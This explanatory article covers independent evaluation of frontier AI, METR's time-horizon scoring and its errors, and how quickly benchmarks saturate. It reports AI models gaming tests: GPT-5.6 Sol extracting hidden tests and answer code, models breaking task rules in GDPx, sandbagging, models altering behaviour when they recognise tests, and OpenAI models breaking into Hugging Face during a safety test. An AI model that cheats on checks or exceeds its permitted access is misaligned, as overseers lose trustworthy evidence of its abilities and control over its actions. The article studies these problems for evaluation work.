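# Independent evaluation of frontier AI: measurement that keeps pace, conflicts of interest and full-time outside monitoring

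## What AI evaluations are and why outsiders are asked to run them

An AI evaluation is a structured test or investigation of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, evaluate their own models and use the results to help decide whether to release them. A third-party evaluator is a separate organisation that evaluates a developer's models or practices. Since 2023 a few such organisations have tested frontier models before release, mostly at the developers' invitation. By 2026 critics of these arrangements were asking for evaluation methods that improve as fast as the models, evaluators whose income and prospects do not depend on the result, and embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer and follow its work continuously instead of testing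 a finished model.

### What evaluators test

A capability test measures whether a model can carry out a task. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began by testing for self-replication, meaning whether a model could earn money, buy computing power with it and run more copies of itself. In tests of this kind, a program gives the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of possible actions. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, described how METR's researchers helped models succeed by searching for the prompts that worked best, supplying tools and training the models further on the component skills. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. Failure without it is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model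 with all that help comes nowhere near self-replication, as was the case for the models of early 2024, METR can be fairly confident that neither the released version nor a slightly stronger one will manage it.

Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test, and testers could not tell it from a model that cannot do the task by the score alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, for the launch of GPT-5, the company gave several outside groups access to the model's chain of thought, the working text a model produces on the way to an answer. The testers could check this text for sandbagging and for scheming, where a model covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

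In a safeguard test, people attack the protections around a model. Often they try to coax a chatbot into giving information it should refuse, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers can also red-team a company's internal safeguards. A METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

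A review of company practice may involve no contact with a model. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers compared what developers had promised and published. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

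Most of these tests measure a proxy for the danger. To assess whether a chatbot could help someone build a bioweapon, for example, evaluators test whether it can supply the relevant facts, or whether volunteers plan faster with it than without it. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, warns against reading too much into either measure. A model's correct answer does not show that the information was hard to find elsewhere. In one study of planning for biological attacks, differences in participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

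### From training to release

A model passes through several stages before the public sees it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of data, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Further training shapes the model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Developers can also make a "helpful-only" version, which refuses nothing, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff often start using the new model before anyone outside the company can, which is called internal deployment. Some models never go beyond this stage. The developer releases the others to customers and usually updates them later.

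The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, divides the usual assessment into two steps. Internal teams first establish whether a model has dangerous capabilities, then whether the mitigations (measures against misuse or accident) are good enough. Outsiders can contribute to both. In practice the steps repeat. Patricia Paskov, a specialist in evaluation standards, described the process in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) as testing, fixing and testing again before the decision on release.

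Outside testers mostly start late, shortly before release, with an early checkpoint or a near-final version. Some test after release, as METR did with the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, without their developer's involvement. Far less outside testing happens during training and internal deployment, which some evaluators now consider more dangerous stages. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted him a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. If he is right, a test just before release comes too late.

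### Who the outside evaluators are

METR is the best known of the nonprofits. It has mainly studied what AI agents can do unsupervised on a computer, and it now also studies whether agents might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. Donations fund most of METR's work, and it has accepted no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming and related deception. It published a report on OpenAI's o1 model after OpenAI reviewed the text. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, builds public tools for understanding AI systems.

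Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government and works with METR, which it also helps fund. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can also test in classified settings, which a nonprofit ordinarily cannot.

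The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, and members use it to disclose how much time and access they had. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works towards external audits of all frontier developers but does not aim to become a large auditor. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, helped launch the Forum through AVERI. But in *The Launch of AVERI*, he called AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and asked for a far more detailed one.

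### From the first outside tests to resident evaluators

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. That year she founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, and it later became METR. In March 2023, ARC Evals reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the first outside evaluations of their kind.

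These tests were limited by later standards. OpenAI gave the testers several early versions of GPT-4 but not the version it later released, which had a longer context (it could take in more text at once) and solved some problems better. The testers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, the document that accompanies a release and summarises its testing, that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version. The testers had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. METR later objected to people calling the work an audit. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

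Governments had meanwhile begun to build policy on testing. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included testing for self-replication. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring NIST to write testing guidelines and companies to report their test results. The following month 29 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed safety testing in the Bletchley Declaration. According to Henshall, by March 2024 Barnes and other researchers were warning that these measures relied on tests that did not yet exist. "The evals are not ready," said Chris Painter, METR's policy director.

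Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, was harsher, accusing METR and others of risking "safetywashing", in which early scientific results are used to justify development that remains dangerous. Barnes agreed that it would be best to stop building larger models until people understood the risks, but defended the tests as an improvement in the absence of such a halt. She argued that when a company publishes a flawed plan, others can at least improve it. Her defence holds only if outsiders can press for improvements, and in 2024 no company was required to give them access.

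Over the next two years, outside testing became more regular but not compulsory. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That November, nine countries and the European Union set up a network of such institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). In August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. METR's public list of model evaluation reports has one entry for 2023, three for 2024 and nine for 2025.

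The list has only two entries for 2026, up to late September. METR also spent part of the year on two exercises in assessing the risks from developers' own AI systems, and it now proposes that developers share evidence about incidents, internal controls and how fast AI is accelerating their research. The wider debate has moved in the same direction. AVERI launched in January with a call for audits based on deep access to non-public information. NPR reported that in September Anthropic announced the field's first partnership with embedded evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar one.

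### Three separate weaknesses

Evaluators themselves criticize their methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalize results beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to many interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes evaluation harder still. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

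None of them treated the tests as worthless. Mallen thought there was now strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing any goal beyond that task. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considered evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence about safety. But if Selsam is right, the kind of evidence Mallen relies on will become harder to get as models improve.

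Self-assessment also creates a conflict of interest, because the developer chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model, interprets the score and profits from the release. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told a university workshop in October 2024 that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker. OpenAI acknowledges a milder version of this problem, listing protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outsiders. But a company can withdraw its invitation, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators who depend on voluntary access have to stay on the companies' good side.

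A test before release covers one version of a model over a few days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and reduced its plans to fit, but received only four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, says outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) link short windows, along with limited access and information, to less rigorous evaluations and lower confidence in the results. More time would help, but a longer test of a nearly finished model would still miss what happened during its training and months of internal use.

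Fixing any one of these problems leaves the others largely in place. Even with flawless tests, a developer that assesses itself could still choose which tests to run, which checkpoint to run them on, and what to publish. An evaluator with no stake in the result can still be wrong, because a model that recognises a test will mislead them as easily as it would an evaluator with a stake. SecureBio is a nonprofit, but it still got only four days for its evaluation. A permanent presence doesn't guarantee independence either. Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff are to work inside Anthropic, also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to companies.

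The remedies can also conflict. Better methods require people who know frontier models well, and there are few of them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have already had contact with the companies.

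## How a capability test is scored and where its errors come from

METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement of what frontier models can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR publishes its data and code, and several outsiders have used them to recompute the results. Their corrections and METR's own show in unusual detail how a capability test is scored and how large its errors can be.

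### From human working time to a score

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In one eight-hour task, the model has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Scoring software checks every answer. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

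METR then times people on the same tasks. For the original suite, professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff adjust the scaffold on a small development set, then do six independent runs of every task in a larger test set. They score each run as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance. Software and staff search the runs for cheating, and reviewers settle the doubtful cases. The process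 usually takes at least one to two weeks, about as much notice as outside testers tend to get before a release.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and β that best match the observed successes and failures. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the units of β but not the curve.) For any other probability p, the matching task length is

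t = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p)) / β)

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.4 doublings. At 80% the term ln(p/(1 − p)) is ln 4, about 1.39, and dividing that by 3.4 gives a slope of about 0.4 per doubling. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 a 50% chance on a task of nearly five hours, 40% on one twice as long and 31% on one four times as long.

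GPT-5, released a few months before Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a slope of about 0.56. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Part of this difference may come from the curve, so it doesn't necessarily show that the newer model was far more able but hardly more reliable.

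Alexander Barry of METR (2026) showed that occasional failures on very easy tasks can distort a model's estimated time horizons. These failures make the fitted logistic curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Across the alternative curves Barry considered reasonable, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. He also described a plain mistake, corrected in March 2026, that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 20%.

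### Sampling error and related tasks

A different set of tasks would have produced a different score. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share (roughly, the error to expect from the luck of the draw) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With five tasks and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/5), or about 22 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval, two standard errors either way, would run from about 6% to 94%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 100 tasks. METR (2026) had only five tasks for testing the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. One was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which gives a finer result than pass or fail, so the formula does not apply exactly, but five tasks are still a narrow base for a judgement about AI research as a whole.

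The formula assumes that tasks are independent, so it understates the error when they are related. A model that cannot handle a certain file format will fail every task that uses it, and the fifth failure provides almost no new information beyond the first. Suppose tasks come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation r. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If all five tasks belong to one family and r is 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises from 22 points to 39.

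METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families. To stop large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. It calculates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its results, first by family, then by task within each family, then by attempt, and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score.

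Repeating a task adds less information than independent trials would, because an AI system tends to get the same result each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on all 228 tasks. A system's runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if runs were independent. A 50% time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

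The human times are also uncertain. METR's Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

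METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, which causes an error in the opposite direction. Nearly half the attempts on its longer original tasks failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 blog post by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, estimates that taking these failures into account would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. It also finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. AI wrote most of the code for the analysis, but ErnestScribbler has published it for others to check. The correction for failed attempts and Barry's correction may partly cancel out, but nobody has combined them in one analysis, so the net error is unknown.

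### Whether the tasks measure the right thing

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. Nguyen and Fithian set out five questions for judging it in time horizons:

- Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
- Does one number for a system's ability and one for a task's difficulty describe the results well enough?
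- Does human time mean the same thing from task to task, and have the researchers measured it well?
- Does human time predict whether an AI will succeed?
- Does an equal step in human time mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assumed favourable answers to the first three and tested the last two. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole suite but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where a half-hour task was about as hard for an AI as a two-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their method also gives each system a general ability score that makes no reference to minutes. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure general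 ability at software tasks well even where its conversion into human hours is inaccurate.

How well the tasks represent real work is harder to establish, and several findings point to a gap. Kwa and colleagues tested models on problems from METR's own software, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who doesn't know the project. Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as novelty and limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

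Automatic scoring hides part of the gap between passing a test and producing work that people would accept. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which models repair faults in real software projects and automated tests check the repairs. METR asked maintainers of such projects to judge recent AI agents' repairs that had passed the tests, and reported in its *Notes* that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Passing showed that the program worked on the tested cases, but the maintainers also had to decide whether they wanted the code in their project.

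The time a task takes humans can be a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with models' success on them. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

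In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is becoming more difficult. In one new task, METR's staff marked AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are direct evidence against treating a software horizon as a measure of research ability, since research depends heavily on judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

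*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and concludes that the models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts suggest. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect, because benchmarks need answers that a machine can mark, which favours clear-cut problems. But the workplace data also has a selection effect, because employees choose which jobs to give the models. If they hand over harder jobs as the models improve, measured success at work will rise more slowly than ability.

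### Defective tasks and leaked answers

Some benchmark problems are broken. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. METR's maintainers found that the benchmark also passed code that nobody would use. These errors do not reliably cancel out, and their balance differs from model to model.

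Mathematics is easier to mark than software, but its benchmarks have defects too. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, corrected errors in 42% of the collection's problems. Such defects matter more as models improve. A weak model fails a hard problem whether or not the official answer is right, but as models get stronger, wrong official answers account for a growing share of their apparent failures.

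Faulty tasks matter most when a test measures high reliability. METR's Kwa estimates that measuring a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero, however good the model was.

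METR keeps most of its tasks private to guard against leaks. When Barry left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Barry thought Opus 4.6 was probably just good at problems of that type.

### Too little elicitation

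A model can also score badly because the testers set it up badly. The scaffold, the instructions and the computing budget all affect the result, sometimes greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a system has to work out the rules for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with a scaffold tailored to the developer's system, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral figure is better for comparing developers, because all of them use the same software, but the higher one is more relevant to concerns about what Astra could do for a skilled user.

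Safeguards have a similar effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave models long, realistic jobs in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and published the results as GDPx in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%, but SemiAnalysis thought safety filters had held both back. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reported that Astra came first when the three fields in which the filters operated (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) were excluded. The full ranking is more useful to customers who will get the model with its filters on, but an evaluator estimating dangerous capability needs a helpful-only version.

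The main difficulty with elicitation is knowing when to stop. If changing the scaffold raises the score, that proves the earlier test underestimated the model, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that nobody could get a higher one. Capability results are therefore closer to lower bounds than to estimates, unless cheating or leaked answers have inflated them.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can bias a score in either direction, because a model may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities but behave better than usual on a test of behaviour.

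METR tried this on GPT-5 by planting false labels in some of its tasks. The model refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous hacking ability or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. METR changed only the labels, so the extra refusals are fairly strong evidence that the model's beliefs about a test changed its results. According to a passage from METR's report quoted by Ivanov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, the model rarely mentioned the labels in its final answer. Someone who read only the answers would therefore usually have missed why it refused more often.

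The problem has grown quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker recalled first seeing Claude Sonnet 3.7 make unprompted remarks about being tested, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. OpenAI's o3 showed significantly stronger signs. OpenAI has since found that, from o3 onwards, its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training on ordinary skills continued. The increase appeared in tests of capability, tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and games. If ordinary training produces this habit, developers cannot remove it just by keeping safety tests out of the training data.

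In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. They had used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Models could often tell the difference because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a temptation that testers plant to see whether a model will misbehave. Such a model could show its full ability in capability tests and its best conduct in alignment tests. Good results on both types are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be, although the finding does not show that models follow this strategy.

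### How cheating moved one result from 11 hours to more than 270

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a single scoring decision. METR had access to the finished model, its raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its own scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risk, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

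METR ran Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

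| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

None of the three rules measures what Sol can do without cheating. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the problem properly, so counting every cheating run as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting them all as successes gives a stolen answer the same credit as a real solution. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. The suite has few long tasks to begin with, and METR already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

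METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. These conclusions may well be right, but they rest partly on the developer's own measurements, which an outside test is supposed to check.

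METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. METR added that testing before release cannot establish whether such models had improved or were hiding their misbehaviour, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

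Models other than Sol also cheat. In GDPx, models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. Two evaluators could therefore report different cheating rates, and different horizons, for the same model.

### What a mature measurement would state

A mature report would begin with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. METR's summary on Opus 5.5 comes close. It states two questions: whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It also lists what METR did not assess, including whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. "The model has a 12-hour horizon" is much vaguer until the evaluator specifies which tasks, which people and what success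 rate it refers to.

A good statement of uncertainty would cover more than the choice of tasks. METR's usual interval leaves out the choice of curve, the treatment of cheating, and errors in estimating how long the tasks take people. For Sol, the treatment of cheating mattered most. An evaluator can deal with such choices by setting the main rule before seeing any results, then publishing the result under each reasonable alternative. METR's three figures for Sol were more useful than the 11.3-hour figure would have been alone.

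The evaluator would then report the test conditions: the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the scaffold, the prompts, the computing budget, the number of runs, and the time spent on elicitation. The report would also state how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and the method used to check this. Disclosures under AEF-1, which is voluntary, already cover some of this.

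The hardest thing to show is that the score predicts behaviour outside the test. METR's study of software maintainers is one example of how to collect evidence for this. An evaluator could go further by writing down a forecast before release, such as the share of a model's repairs that maintainers will accept, and comparing it with the share they accept over the following months. Evaluators can't wait for the real outcome to check a forecast about dangerous abilities, so they would have to rely on related evidence, such as controlled trials with volunteers or records of what models do inside the company, and publicly justify what they infer from it about the danger itself.

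## How quickly tests wear out and what replacing them in time requires

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them or measures further progress. Evaluation would mature faster than AI systems if valid new tests arrived before the old ones saturated, and if uncertainty about dangerous abilities shrank with each generation of models. A new test has to be valid as well as difficult, and validating it takes time because someone must check the answers, find out how hard the tasks are for people, and show that the score measures the ability in question.

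### How long three tests lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics collection. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected version (97.6%). It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated three months after the corrected version came out.

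Between January and October 2025, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from 5% to 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) gave these figures in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* to explain why they were updating the International AI Safety Report early.

ARC-AGI-3 wore out even faster. People can solve all of its puzzle environments, but the best frontier model scored 0.5% around the launch in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on July 24, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On September 3, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold, which leaves about a third of the benchmark's range or almost none. The benchmark lost most of its range in under six months,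 even though the early score of 0.5% made it look as if it would last for years.

METR's task suite has the best-documented history. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and by autumn 2025 frontier models could complete many of them. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the new version "nearly saturated". On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues describe appeared 28 weeks later, on November 20. Until then, METR's published suite could not reliably measure the strongest models. By November 26, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI had released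 two further models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

METR therefore missed the first condition by about half a year. It did no better on the second, as the 95% intervals around its 50% time horizons show. The first three rows below come from METR's January table, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row uses METR's standard rule for cheating.

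| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |

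Enlarging the suite made METR's estimates more precise for a while. On the original tasks, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was more than 11 times the lower end, and the January version cut that to 4.3 times. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart, and the added precision was lost. Lee explains that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

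A wide interval matters only when it includes levels of ability that would change a decision. METR's interval for one early version of GPT-4 ran from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, proportionally wider than the one for GPT-5, but even its upper end was too low to worry anyone. An interval that reaches 66 hours is much more likely to include levels that would change a decision.

### Calculating a test's remaining life

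If time horizons grow at a steady rate, evaluators can estimate when a test will run out. Call the current horizon H, the longest horizon the test can measure C (its ceiling), and the time the horizon takes to double D. After a time t the horizon is H × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to C and solving for t gives the remaining life, L:

L = D × log₂(C / H)

Suppose, for illustration, that a test has a 16-hour ceiling, a model has a 2-hour horizon and horizons double every four months. The ceiling is eight times the model's horizon, which is three doublings, so the test has 12 months left. Raising the ceiling to 32 hours adds one doubling, or four months, whatever the model's starting horizon.

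The cost of those four months keeps rising. Suppose that evaluators want 20 tasks at the ceiling and three successful human attempts at each.

| Ceiling | Life from a 2-hour horizon | Human hours for the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12 months | 960 |
| 32 hours | 16 months | 1,920 |
| 64 hours | 20 months | 3,840 |
| 128 hours | 24 months | 7,680 |

Extending the test's life from one year to two requires eight times as much human working time. These totals leave out failed attempts, which are common on long tasks.

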